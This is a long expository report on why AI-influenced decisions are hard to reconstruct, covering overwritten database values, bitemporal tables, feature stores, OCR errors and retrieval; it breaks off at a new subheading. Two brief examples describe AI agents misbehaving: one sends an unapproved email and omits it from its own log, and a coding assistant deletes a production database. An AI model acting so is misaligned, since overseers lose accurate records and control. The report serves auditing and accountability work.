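# Unrecorded Inputs to AI-Influenced Decisions: What Goes Missing and How to Record It

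## What it takes to reconstruct a decision

Banks, public agencies and police forces use AI systems to help make decisions about people. Some of these systems are short formulas that turn a few figures into a credit score. Others are large language models that can summarise a benefit claim or draft a police report. An *AI-influenced decision* is a decision about a person or a matter that draws on the output of such a system, whether or not a human makes the final choice.

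Someone may need to reconstruct a decision long after it was made, perhaps because an applicant appeals, a regulator opens an inquiry, or the organisation discovers a fault in its own software and has to work out whom it affected. This requires the decision's inputs. An *input* here is anything that could have changed the decision, including data, documents, model outputs, settings, instructions and the actions of staff. Programmers usually use the word more narrowly, for the data that goes into a model. Most organisations routinely store the outcome, but the inputs tend to be spread across several systems that weren't built to work together, and some are never recorded. *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and call other software as they go. It observes that existing records rarely connect the information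 an agent received, how it acted and who authorised the result.

Whether a decision can be reconstructed depends largely on what kind of record survives. An *application log* is the running list of technical events that software records for the people who maintain it. A *decision record* is what an organisation keeps about one decision so that someone who was absent at the time can review it. Even a long log may be of little use to a reviewer. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database. The log has an entry for the call but includes neither the query nor the data returned, so a reviewer cannot tell what the agent found.

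*Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for AI agents, lists six questions that an auditor might ask after a decision, such as whether the system admitted a request and whether anyone can re-derive its choice. An auditor could answer two of them from an ordinary log of admissions and refusals, and all six from the system's own decision records. The same people designed the system, the records and the questions, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement of how much an ordinary log leaves out.

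*Reconstruction* means establishing from evidence which inputs produced a past decision, and how. *Replay* is narrower and means running the same system again on the recorded inputs to see whether it returns the same output.

### A declined loan with three possible histories

Take an invented lender that scores applications with a one-line formula:

Score = 640 − 300 × (monthly debt payments ÷ monthly income) + 8 × years in job

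The lender approves applications that score 560 or above. One applicant pays €858 a month on existing debts and has held the same job for two years. The lender's files record the outcome of this application only as "declined". When the applicant complains some months later, a complaints officer finds a monthly income of €2,860 in the customer database. On that figure, debt payments are 0.30 of income and the score is 640 − 90 + 16 = 566, so the application should have been approved.

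At least three sequences of events could have produced these files. In the first, the database showed an income of €2,451 on the day of the decision. Debt payments were 0.35 of that, the score was 551, and the system declined the application. Somebody changed the income figure afterwards. In the second, the income was already €2,860 and the score was 566, but the cut-off was 570 at the time and the lender has since lowered it. In the third, the income and the cut-off were the same as now, the system recommended approval, and an underwriter (the employee who assesses credit risk) overrode it.

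| What happened | Score and cut-off on the day | Possible error | Who answers for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income figure | 551 against 560 | Wrong or outdated income data | Whoever supplied or entered the figure | Correct the data and decide again |
| Higher cut-off | 566 against 570 | A cut-off stricter than it should have been | The team that sets credit policy | Reassess everyone who scored at least 560 but under 570 |
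| Override | 566 against 560 | A poor human judgment | The underwriter and the underwriter's manager | Have a second underwriter review the file |

If the officer wrongly assumes a data error and reruns only this application when the cause was the cut-off, the applicant gets the loan but everyone else who scored between 560 and 570 stays declined. Other histories are also possible besides these three. The debt figure may have changed, the lender may have altered the weights in the formula, or two things may have gone wrong together.

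Each history also leaves open whether there was an error at all. An income of €2,451 may have been accurate at the time, if the applicant got a pay rise a month later. Since August 2016, the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool that gives staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for each referral. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with scores recalculated afterwards. The two often agreed or nearly agreed. Some mismatches arose because database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some items. Others arose without any error, because the facts on file had changed as cases developed. For example, the file might now name a different person as the perpetrator.

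The difference could matter a good deal in an individual case. When a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the referral without an investigation, so a shift of a point or two near that threshold could change whether they needed approval. The researchers could separate the two causes because they had both the original values and the recalculated ones, while the invented lender has only the recalculated value.

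### Why a transparent formula does not help

Understanding how a model works, a common focus of discussions about AI and accountability, is neither enough to reconstruct a decision nor always necessary. In the loan example, the formula fits on one line and the complaints officer can work it out on paper, yet the officer still cannot tell the applicant what happened. Nobody can trace step by step how a large language model turns a page of text into a recommendation, but a lender that kept both, along with the underwriter's response, could still report what the model was given, what it recommended and what the underwriter then did.

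Judging whether a decision was right is a separate task from reconstructing it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what decision records must contain, uses *fidelity* for whether a record truthfully describes the decision and *merits* for whether the decision was a good one. A faithful record of a bad decision is valuable because a reviewer can use it to find the error. Brandes points out that European Union courts make a similar distinction, treating an inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect whatever they conclude about the substance of the decision.

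The Apple Card investigation did both tasks in turn, first reconstructing the decisions and then judging their merits. In November 2019 customers alleged on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, gave women lower credit limits than men, and one complained that a customer service agent could not explain the algorithm. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the bank was able to identify the factors behind its decision for every person who had complained to the regulator, including credit score, income, existing debt and missed payments. The regulator then asked whether those factors were lawful and fitted the bank's own credit policy, and it analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for signs of unequal treatment. It found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's transparency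 towards customers. Anyone disputing that conclusion would be disputing the merits, because the facts of each decision had already been established.

Replaying a decision can support a reconstruction but can't replace it. When the complaints officer puts today's figures through today's formula and gets an approval, the mismatch shows that something was different on the day, but not what. A match wouldn't prove that the inputs and process were the same, because different ones can produce the same output. Pang and colleagues describe two purchasing decisions that both end in "approve" and would look identical to anyone who compared only the outputs. In one, an AI agent reads a current warning about the supplier, applies the valid purchasing policy, gets confirmation that the budget is sufficient and passes its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the warning is out of date,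 the budget check times out and an informal override produces the same answer.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, proposes adding a replay test to the records. Auditors would replay a sample of past decisions and report how often the output matches and why it diverges when it does not. A fixed formula always gives the same output for the same inputs, so a mismatch means the inputs differed. Some AI models give different outputs on identical inputs, so for them a mismatch is weaker evidence that the inputs differed.

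### When a question has an answer

The loan example suggests a general rule. We can answer a question about a past decision from the surviving evidence if and only if every history that could have left exactly that evidence gives the same answer.

The lender declined the application in all three histories, so that question is settled. It is still open whether the score reached 560 and whether a member of staff changed the outcome. The score reached 560 if the cut-off was higher or an underwriter stepped in, but fell short if the income figure was lower. New evidence can only rule out more histories, so a settled question stays settled as long as the evidence is genuine.

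Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this rule for statements such as "a person approves every external email". In the proof, two possible worlds give an auditor identical records, but the statement is true in one and false in the other. A sound method of checking must then return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the statement were false and "contradicted" would be wrong if it were true. Suppose an agent sends three emails, the third without approval, and leaves the third out of its own log. The log is then identical to the one it would have produced if it had sent only the first two, so an auditor can't tell from the log whether a person approved every email.

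Database theory calls the same condition completeness. In a database with gaps, an answer is certain if it holds however the gaps are filled, and possible if it holds for at least one way of filling them. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) explains that a query over such a database is complete when its certain and possible answers are the same.

The rule can also help an investigator, as a small puzzle from digital forensics shows. *Analysis of Evidence Using Formal Event Reconstruction* (James, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2013) analyses an office with one printer and two users, Alice and Bob. Alice says she never prints and should not have to share the cost. The printer stores each new job in the first free slot of a list. After printing a job, it marks the slot as free but leaves the owner's name there until another job overwrites it. It accepts only one job at a time from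 each user. The list started out empty, and an investigator now finds Bob's name in the first two slots and nothing after them.

Alice must have printed something, even though both of the printer's slots now hold Bob's name. If only Bob had used the printer, his one waiting job would always have gone into the first slot, and the second would still be empty. The second slot was used only because both of them had jobs waiting at the same time, and Bob's later printing overwrote Alice's name. James and colleagues confirmed this mechanically by modelling every sequence of events the printer allows and removing those in which Alice prints. None of the remaining sequences ends with Bob's name in both slots. Investigators cannot tell how often or when Alice printed, because one job from her fits the evidence as well as twenty.

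The method comes from earlier work by Gladyshev and Patel, who traced a system backwards from its final state through all the scenarios that could have led there. It depends on an accurate description of the machine, which here consists of the manufacturer's account and the assumption that there were only two users. *Automated Inference of Past Action Instances in Digital Investigations* (2014) warns that for real systems the number of possible states soon becomes too large to compute. A reviewer therefore can't enumerate every history of a bank's computer systems, but can still apply the rule informally by asking whether some history other than the favoured explanation would have left the same files.

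If the complaints officer finds no override for this application in the log of staff actions, that rules one out only if the log would certainly have recorded it. Zhao describes a case in which an email needed prior permission, no surviving record shows that permission, and the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because permission may have been given and recorded in the lost log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes it a design requirement that a reconstruction can represent a missing record differently from an event that never happened.

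Better organisation of the surviving records does not make up for an input that nobody captured. Pang and colleagues built a system that stores each decision as a graph, with links from evidence to tools to approvals, and then planted faults in it. In 40 cases, a tool had timed out but the graph did not record it, and a detector given only the graph classed all 40 as harmless. In a larger experiment, the detector had to flag 90 differences whose effect on the decision could not be determined from the evidence. It flagged none when given only the graph, 60 when also given the conditions under which the replay ran, and all 90 when given the results of separate checks as well. These were artificial faults in controlled tests, but the detector improved when it received new facts, as the rule predicts.

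### Partial answers and recovered evidence

Whether a decision can be reconstructed depends on which question is being asked about it. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of an AI coding assistant on the Replit platform that deleted a company's production database in July 2025. It is possible to establish that the assistant deleted the database, but it may not be possible to establish on whose authority it acted, under which policy or from what reasoning. Solozobov then checked example traces in six commercial formats for recording what agents do. A reader could fully recover between 42.9% and 85.7% of the necessary properties, depending on the format, and the only gap common to all six was the agent's reasoning. These percentages are rough because the study had one annotator and one worked example per format. The more useful finding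 is that a reader can answer some questions about a decision but not others from the same trace.

Partial evidence can also narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose the complaints officer finds a dated policy document showing that the cut-off was 560 on the day of the decision, and establishes that the log of staff actions is complete and shows no override. The income figure is still missing, but only a score below 560 can now explain the decline. With €858 of debt payments and two years in the job, a score that low requires a debt ratio above 0.32, and so an income figure below about €2,681. The officer can tell the applicant that the system used an income well below today's €2,860, and can start looking for the reason. This assumes that the formula and the other two figures have not changed.

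A gap in the main record need not be permanent either. Backups, old emails and a supplier's own files may hold what the lender's database has lost, and a single recovered value can also rule out some explanations for the decision. If a backup from the day of the decision shows an income of €2,451, the score was 551 and the system would have declined the application under either cut-off, leaving no approval for an underwriter to override. The officer then knows that the low income was enough to cause the decline, even without knowing which cut-off was in force. If the backup shows €2,860, the lower income is ruled out, and the remaining possible explanations are the cut-off and the underwriter. An email from the following week announcing that the cut-off will fall from 570 to 560 would point to the cut-off, because it would show that the higher one still applied on the day of the decision.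 Proof that the cut-off was already 560 would instead mean that the system must have approved the loan and that something after the scoring step must have reversed the approval, whether or not anybody recorded it.

Recovered evidence has weaknesses. A midnight backup shows the income on record at midnight, which may differ from the income on record when the decision was made at three in the afternoon. The company that supplied the income data may have kept a copy of what it sent, but that copy does not prove that the lender's system read it correctly. Memory is weaker still. If the officer asks the underwriter what happened, the underwriter may give a reason that seems obvious now but played no part at the time. Courts have long worried about reasons given after the fact. According to Brandes, the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges should review an agency's action on the grounds the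 agency gave when it acted; the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. An email from the day of the decision can deserve different weight from a statement written for the appeal, even if the wording is identical.

### Decision provenance and reviewability

The idea that organisations should keep records with this kind of inquiry in mind owes much to two overlapping groups of researchers at Cambridge. In scientific computing, researchers record the lineage of their data so that others can reproduce a result. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed doing the same for decisions in *Decision Provenance*. A provenance record would trace data from one system to the next, noting whom it came from, whom it went to and how each system processed and used it. It would also record context such as the system's configuration and staff actions. The paper's main concern was responsibility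 in chains of connected systems. A bad outcome might stem from a faulty sensor, a designer's poor choice of data or a model used for the wrong purpose, and a different organisation may be responsible for each. For the declined loan, the record would trace the value from the employer or payroll service through the database to the formula, the cut-off and the underwriter, and the officer could see where it changed.

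Singh and colleagues also considered how to record the data trail. Developers can build recording into each application, but the record then contains only what they thought to include. Alternatively, the underlying platform can observe all data as it moves, which misses less but produces enormous files that are hard to work with. Neither method records what an employee was thinking, so they accepted that people would have to write that down.

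Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, looked beyond the flow of data to the whole process around it. Their model was English administrative law, under which courts mostly examine how a public body reached its decision, including whether it considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the result was right. They divided automated decision-making into four stages (commissioning a system, building the model, making decisions with it, and investigating afterwards) and asked what an organisation should record at each. When the system is in use, they wanted records of the model's inputs and outputs, what staff saw on the screen and how the system presented it, parameters, versions, timestamps, any exceptional events, and the manual steps. They insisted that these records show what actually happened, because daily practice often differs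 from written procedures. For example, a lender's underwriters may override approvals even though its manual says they never do.

Cobbe and colleagues were equally wary of recording everything, which creates privacy risks and can overwhelm a reviewer. But an incomplete record may direct suspicion to the wrong place. In the lender's files, for example, the income contradicts the outcome, so people are likely to blame the income. Cobbe and colleagues recommended recording information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to ask for it. This is sensible but leaves much undecided, and they said openly that they were not prescribing how to build such a system. Later work has tried to be more specific. Brandes, for example, proposes ten questions that every decision record should answer. Regulators have also taken up parts of the idea. ICO's *Documentation*,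 from the UK data protection regulator's guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions, suggests tracking each update to a model, so that an organisation can explain how the version in use at the time reached its decision and why another version might have differed.

### The comparison with human decisions

People's decisions are hard to recover too, so it is fair to ask why software should meet a stricter standard. In *AI Explainability Explained* (July 2025), the law firm Debevoise argues that a loan officer who turns down a mortgage does not know exactly which factors went into the decision or how much each one weighed. The officer's general view of the economy or a vague doubt about the applicant's second job may have played a part. Interviewers at a law firm may each give a different reason for making a student an offer. Nobody requires a full account of such judgments, and US credit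 law requires only the specific reasons for a refusal. Debevoise concludes that, for most decisions made with generative AI, organisations can already offer as much explanation as people expect from one another.

This argument is persuasive against a demand to see inside the model. It is much weaker against a demand to reconstruct the decision, because Debevoise grants that the law firm can show what data it considered, who considered it and how it reached the decision. Those facts are missing in the loan example. The rules of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer finance, require lenders to keep for 25 months the application and any other written or recorded information they used in evaluating it. An underwriter who worked from paper would have left a payslip in a folder. When software briefly reads an income field that later changes, there may be no record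 of the figure it used. A request for that figure is a request for information that a careful human process would have preserved anyway.

Of the three histories, the objection applies fully only to the one in which the underwriter overrode the system. Good records can show when the underwriter intervened, which figures were on the screen and what written justification the underwriter gave, but not whether that justification was the real reason. Zhao likewise holds that no log can capture what an approver understood or intended. Asking a language model to explain its own output does not solve the problem, because the model has no knowledge of how it produced that output, and Debevoise therefore considers that its answer "almost certainly won't be accurate".

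The comparison with people supports a higher standard for the calculating part of a decision, because that part is so easy to preserve. The lender's formula uses two weights, a starting value, a cut-off and three facts about the applicant. Anyone who has the seven numbers used on the day can repeat the calculation exactly, which no file on a human judgment has ever allowed.

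## Database values that change after the decision

Three of the seven numbers behind the declined loan (debt payments, income and years in job) came from database tables that staff and software keep updating. Suppose the income figure caused the refusal. On 10 March 2026 the lender took a monthly income of €2,451 from a payslip and entered it in the customer table. On 12 March the system declined the application, and on 9 April an employee changed the income to €2,860.

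In an ordinary business database, a change like this overwrites the old value. Unless the lender keeps earlier versions, the table now contains only €2,860, with no sign that the value changed. The complaints officer needs the *point-in-time value*, which is the value the system held when the decision was made.

### From the customer table to the model

Software usually changes a value several times between the table and the model, and information can disappear at every step. It begins with a join, which collects the applicant's data from several tables by matching rows that share a customer number. A faulty join can be very hard to spot. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system that screens instant bank payments for money laundering, built and tested with about 1.56 million simulated payments. One input was a count of an account's earlier payments, which should have been 0 for a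 new account. But the join added a row of blanks for any account without earlier payments, and the counting command counted that row. Every new account therefore got a count of 1, which would look normal in a stored record. Another fault gave the model the payments an account had received instead of those it had sent. Both faults had passed code review, and only automated tests exposed them.

Next the software calculates *features*, the figures that go into the model, such as the applicant's debt ratio of 0.35. Some systems discard these figures after use, while others keep them in a table and recalculate them every night. After the change on 9 April, the nightly run replaces 0.35 with 0.30. The old ratio was the only remaining number from which the officer could have worked out the old income.

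Blank fields cause a different problem, because most models need a number in every field. Suppose a second applicant has the same debts and the same two years in the job, but leaves the income field empty. The software fills the gap with the average income of recent applicants. If that average is €2,700, the score is just under 561 and the system approves the loan. If the average has fallen to €2,650 a month later, the score is just under 559 and the system declines it. Unless the software also stores a marker showing that it filled in the value, nothing in the model's input distinguishes this applicant from someone who earns €2,700. The wrongly returned zeros at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline were hard to notice for much the same reason, since zero is also a legitimate value.

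Many lenders also buy a credit score from an outside company. If the lender stores only the number, such as 641, a reviewer can't tell whether the score was a day old or six months old, or which version of the supplier's formula produced it. Requesting the score again would return the current score.

### Why a customer number is not the data

Developers often log a customer number instead of the values, to save space or to keep personal data out of log files. The entry for the declined loan might be "customer 4471, 12 March 2026, 15:00, declined". The number only identifies a row, and the contents of that row have since changed. An officer who looks up customer 4471 in September finds the current value, €2,860. The officer can't use the time in the log entry to retrieve the earlier value, because the table doesn't keep earlier versions.

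### A table with two clocks

The obvious fix is to add a new row for each change and leave the old one in place. The rows then need two kinds of date. One records when a fact was true in the world, and the other when the lender's database contained it. Database specialists call these *valid time* and *transaction time*, and a table with both is *bitemporal*. If the applicant had earned €2,860 since January and the March figure was simply wrong, the rows would look like this:

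| customer | income | true_from | true_until | recorded | replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | 2451 | 2026-01-01 | no end | 2026-03-10 11:20 | 2026-04-09 10:30 |
| 4471 | 2860 | 2026-01-01 | no end | 2026-04-09 10:30 | no end |

The following query returns the point-in-time value. It assumes that the database stores "no end" as a date in the far future.

```sql
SELECT income
FROM income_history
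WHERE customer = 4471
  AND true_from <= '2026-03-12 15:00' AND true_until > '2026-03-12 15:00'
  AND recorded  <= '2026-03-12 15:00' AND replaced   > '2026-03-12 15:00';
```

The answer is 2451. If the officer changes both times in the last line to the present, the answer becomes 2860, which is what the lender now believes the applicant was earning on 12 March. The two answers differ, so the lender declined the loan on a wrong figure.

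If the applicant had instead received a pay rise on 1 April, the employee would have entered €2,860 as true from that date and kept €2,451 as true until then. Both queries would return €2,451, and the officer would know that the figure was right when the lender used it. After the correction, a table with only the true_from and true_until dates would return €2,860 for 12 March, although the model never received that figure. A table with only the recording dates would correctly return €2,451 but would not show whether the later change was a correction or a pay rise.

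Without the recording date, most attempts to rebuild an earlier input can fail, as an experiment at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, shows. Its engineers train recommendation models on the list of past actions that the live system had when it chose a video. Some actions reach the database late. *USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the live system had actions from times 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and those from times 4 and 5 arrived afterwards. Rebuilding the list by the time of each action would wrongly include all seven. ByteDance therefore also numbers the actions in order of arrival and leaves out any that arrived after the system chose the video. Over two hours, between 97% and 100% of the rebuilt lists matched the originals exactly with this numbering, against 16% to 25% without it.

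Mismatches would be much rarer in a loan file, because a ByteDance list can contain thousands of actions and a single extra one counts as a mismatch, while an applicant's income changes perhaps once a year. But lenders also receive information late. If a bank reports on 20 March that the applicant cleared a debt on 1 March, a table sorted only by repayment date will show a lower debt for 12 March than the model used that day.

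### Feature stores and the values served live

Many organisations keep calculated features in a *feature store*, a database that supplies them to models. Developers need past values from it for training, because a model should learn only from what was known when each past decision was made. If a lender's training data included payments that applicants missed after getting their loans, the model would look accurate in tests but do badly with new applicants, whose later payments are not yet known.

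Feature stores solve this with a point-in-time join, which finds the value that applied at the time of each past event. Feast, a widely used open-source feature store, documents the technique in *point in time joins*. Its software searches backwards from the time of the event, up to a set age limit. Microsoft's *Point-in-time support using time series feature tables* calls the same technique an "as of" join and illustrates it with sensor readings from a room.

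An organisation that does this for training often can't recover the inputs of a live decision in the same way, because models in use read from a separate store built for speed. In Feast, this store keeps only the latest value for each customer or other entity, according to Feast's *Online store*. The history used for training comes from elsewhere, and its values can differ from those in the live store.

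One reason is delay. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, gives a limit for how old a served value can be:

age ≤ L + W + d

Here L is the time new data takes to arrive, W is the interval between recalculations and d is the delay in reading the value. If data takes 15 seconds to arrive and the software recalculates every 10 seconds, the model receives a value 15 to 25 seconds old, plus the reading delay. A delay of seconds doesn't matter for an income figure. But if the lender refreshes its live store once a night, a correction entered at 10:30 doesn't affect decisions until the next day, while a query on the history table would return the corrected figure for every decision made that afternoon.

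Another reason is substitution. Rajula tested a policy under which the software replaces any value that is too old with the last one that was fresh enough. This can fail badly when the age limit is too strict. No value can be younger than L + d, so with a 15-second arrival time, a 12-second limit rejects every value and the model always runs on substitutes. In a simulation with five features and limits this strict, 92% of decisions differed from those that current data would have produced. The pipeline reported success and gave no warning.

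The error rate depends heavily on the invented workload. In a test of the same policy on real database software, it was 35% with limits below the threshold and zero with limits above it. The comparison also shows that rerunning a system to find out what happened can hide the staleness that affected the original decision if the rerun's timing differs from the original's. In the simulation, the software always read one of the features just after recalculating it, so with a moderate limit that feature never needed a substitute. On the real system, where reads and recalculations ran on independent schedules, it needed a substitute in 60% of requests.

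### Copying the values or keeping the history

The lender has two main ways to preserve point-in-time values, each suited to different questions. It can copy the model's input values into the decision record, or it can keep every version of its tables and store only the customer number and the exact time in the record.

| What a reviewer wants to know | Copied values | Full table history |
|---|---|---|
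| Which figure did the model receive? | Yes | Only if the live store was up to date and the old code survives |
| Was that figure correct? | No | Yes, once someone has entered the correction |
| Did an average replace a blank? | Only if the copy includes a marker | Yes, because the source row is blank |
| Did faulty code produce the figure? | Only with the code version | Only with the code version |

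At a kilobyte per application, the invented lender's copies for a million applications take up one gigabyte, so storage barely matters. Copies need much more storage when a model reads thousands of past events each time. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how every example in Meta's training data contained a full copy of a user's activity history, so the same history was stored repeatedly. Meta's engineers now store the older part once and give each example a pointer with a start time, an end time, a length and an optional code for checking the result. This reduced the amount of data written to a shared training dataset by 46.2%. ByteDance similarly copies about 196 of 2,950 actions on average and fetches the rest from its history.

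These companies were building training data, not records for people to use in appeals, but their design also explains the problem with logging a customer number. Meta's pointer works because an activity history only grows. Guo and colleagues note that software may overwrite ordinary features in place. A customer number points to data that can be overwritten in this way, and it would become a reliable pointer if the lender stopped overwriting the income field.

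Even a history that only grows can lose detail when its records are merged to save space. ByteDance's system, for example, merges a day's records of the same user and item. If it first recorded a watch time of 2 and later one of 5, the merged record contains only the 5. Rebuilding a decision made between the two recordings requires the earlier value, so the engineers also have to keep the unmerged records or an older merged version.

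Neither approach is clearly better for privacy. Copying puts personal data into thousands of decision records, and staff must protect and eventually delete every copy. A full history keeps data in fewer places but includes every old salary and address, even those that never influenced a decision. Deletion also makes the history less reliable as evidence. Meta rebuilds its store daily without the data of deleted accounts, so an old pointer may return fewer events than the model received. The checking code would reveal the difference but couldn't restore the missing events.

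A record can include a *content hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) offers this as an option for confidential material, because the hash can prove which exact file informed a decision without the record containing the file. This helps only if someone still has a copy to compare, so the officer could not use a hash of an overwritten table to find out what the income had been. A hash of the income alone could reveal the income. There are only about 10,000 whole-euro incomes up to €10,000, and anyone with a computer could hash them all in moments and see which one matches.

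Both approaches can fail when the code changes. Even if the money-laundering system had kept a perfect history of its tables, anyone recalculating an old decision after the programmers repaired the faulty join would get 0 earlier payments, although the model had received 1. A copy of the input would correctly contain the 1, but a reviewer might blame the data when the fault was in the code. Abolfadl therefore logs the code revision and a fingerprint of the feature set with every decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, likewise argues that the record for a machine-learning model needs the inputs, the version of the software that prepares the features, and the changes that software made.

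If the lender can do only one of the two, it should copy the values, because only the copy shows what the model received regardless of delays, filled blanks and later repairs. It has to make the copy at the point where the values enter the model, because a logging program that runs its own database query a moment later may record a different figure. The lender should also keep the history for the tables behind its most important decisions, since the copy can't show whether €2,451 was ever the right income.

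### The Houston teachers' scores

A court has considered what happens when people can't check the data behind a score. Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District used a statistical system from the software company SAS to rate many of its teachers by comparing the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it added low scores to its official reasons for not renewing a contract. The teachers' union and individual teachers sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas issued its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) in Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District.

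The teachers could not check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. They received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them, with the share of teaching attributed to each teacher. They did not receive the full set of test scores, the equations or the computer code, because SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not disclose them even to the district. The district did not audit the scores. An expert for the teachers had far more access to the code than any teacher would have and still could not reproduce the scores.

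Access to their own students' results would not have been enough for teachers, because each score depended on comparisons with other teachers' students, and an error elsewhere could change it. The district conceded that mistakes could happen but told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Small errors could matter, because a score of −2.01 fell into a lower category than one of −1.99.

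The court considered the accuracy of the calculation separately from whether the scores measured good teaching. It sided with the district on the second question, holding that the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. It also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it violated equal protection. But it refused to dismiss the claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure, because they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The court said that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the proper remedy for a policy of dismissing people based on secret scores they could not check was to overturn the policy.

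One federal trial court issued this ruling before trial, and the parties settled in October 2017 without going to trial. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores.

The court relied on Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration (1982), in which an appeals court overturned the dismissals of two air traffic controllers. A laboratory had found traces of cocaine in their urine, but the samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted an independent test. The Houston court applied the same principle because the teachers could not test the evidence against them either.

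However, someone trying to reconstruct a decision may be able to obtain data that was withheld, but not data that was lost. In Houston, SAS withheld the code and data. A court could in principle order disclosure to an expert under a duty of confidentiality, and the expert could then check the scores. No order could have brought back the urine samples. Secrecy can also hide a loss, because until a company opens its files, outsiders can't tell whether it kept the exact data behind an old score. The lender's missing income figure is lost, as the samples were. Even if the lender's staff cooperate fully and hand over the entire customer table, the officer will find only €2,860.

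## Documents, recordings and retrieved text

Even a full history of the customer table can't show how a wrong figure got into it. The lender took the income of €2,451 from the applicant's uploaded photo of a payslip. Suppose the payslip showed €2,860 and the lender's software misread it.

### The misread payslip

Optical character recognition (OCR), or text recognition, turns an image of a page into text that software can search and use in calculations. A crease or shadow can make it mistake one digit for another, and the wrong digit looks no different from a correct one in the output. Many OCR programs give each word a confidence score, but a customer table usually has no field for it. Once a lender has entered a customer's income from a photographed document, it may keep the photograph, the recognised text, both or neither.

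With the photograph alone, the complaints officer can see that the payslip showed €2,860 and that the lender declined the loan on a wrong figure, but not whether the software or an employee made the mistake. Running the software again wouldn't settle this, because it could read the payslip correctly today and still have misread it in March. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested how repeatable such software is. When sixteen documents were processed at once, with no special measures to keep the results identical, the recognised text of 13 of 42 scanned documents differed from an earlier run. Suzuki counted any changed character as a difference and did not measure accuracy, so some differences may have been trivial.

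If the officer has only the recognised text, they will see "gross pay 2,451". This matches the customer table, so the officer will probably conclude that the payslip showed that amount. The rest of the text may reveal the error. If it shows deductions of €612 and net pay of €2,248, the gross pay must have been €2,860. The officer can make that check only if the lender kept the text of the whole page.

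With neither, the officer has only a number. It could come from a misreading, a typing error or a payslip for another month. It could also be the applicant's correct basic pay, with €409 of overtime left out. The applicant may still have the payslip, but it wouldn't show which file the lender received.

If the lender kept both the payslip image and the text extracted from it, the officer can compare them and trace the mistake to text recognition. A typing error probably affects one applicant, but software that misreads one employer's payslips may have misread hundreds, all of which the lender would have to check. The lender could avoid many such errors by asking for the employer's original digital file, which usually contains the characters themselves. Only 100 of the 3,150 pages in Suzuki's main collection needed text recognition, and the documents that didn't need it gave identical text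 in every rerun.

### From the document to the prompt

The lender's formula needs one number from the payslip. A language model can work with whole documents, but its *prompt*, which is all the text that goes into the model, often includes only parts of them. Software prepares the prompt in several steps, and each can leave something out.

Retrieval usually begins by splitting long documents into passages, which are 1,400 characters long in Suzuki's system. A split can separate a rule from its exception, so that the model receives one without the other. The passages normally stay in a search index until someone rebuilds it. The program code sets where documents are split, so a later version may split the same document differently.

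The software then ranks the passages by how well they match the question and puts the best few in the prompt. Unless a developer has arranged to save them, the scores and the rejected passages are lost once the model has answered. In Suzuki's sample, the full set of documents for one device was 31,000 to 119,000 characters long, while a prompt with the six best passages was 7,200 to 8,700. A list of the documents the model could search therefore shows little about what it received.

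Even the selected text may be too long, because every language model has a limit on how much text it can process at once. Some software cuts off the excess. Suppose an applicant uploads 40 pages of bank statements, oldest first, and only the first 30 fit. The model never receives the latest months, which include a pay rise. The lender still has all 40 pages on file, so a reviewer could assume that the model received them too, unless the record shows where the software cut the text.

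Some systems also have a model summarise a document before another model or a person uses it. The summary is normally kept, but details that seemed unimportant at the time may be lost. IPCSG's patient blog post *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025) describes a hypothetical example that Goodman and Morgan gave in the New England Journal of Medicine. A patient has a burning pain across the side that hurts to touch but doesn't get worse with movement. The AI-written note reduces this to "musculoskeletal back pain" and recommends physical therapy. The missing details could have pointed to shingles without a rash.

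An organisation can capture the result of all these steps by saving the prompt exactly as the model received it. A million prompts as long as Suzuki's six-passage ones would take up less than nine gigabytes. But a saved prompt doesn't show what the software left out, so a reviewer who suspects an omission also needs the source documents.

### The same question with different passages

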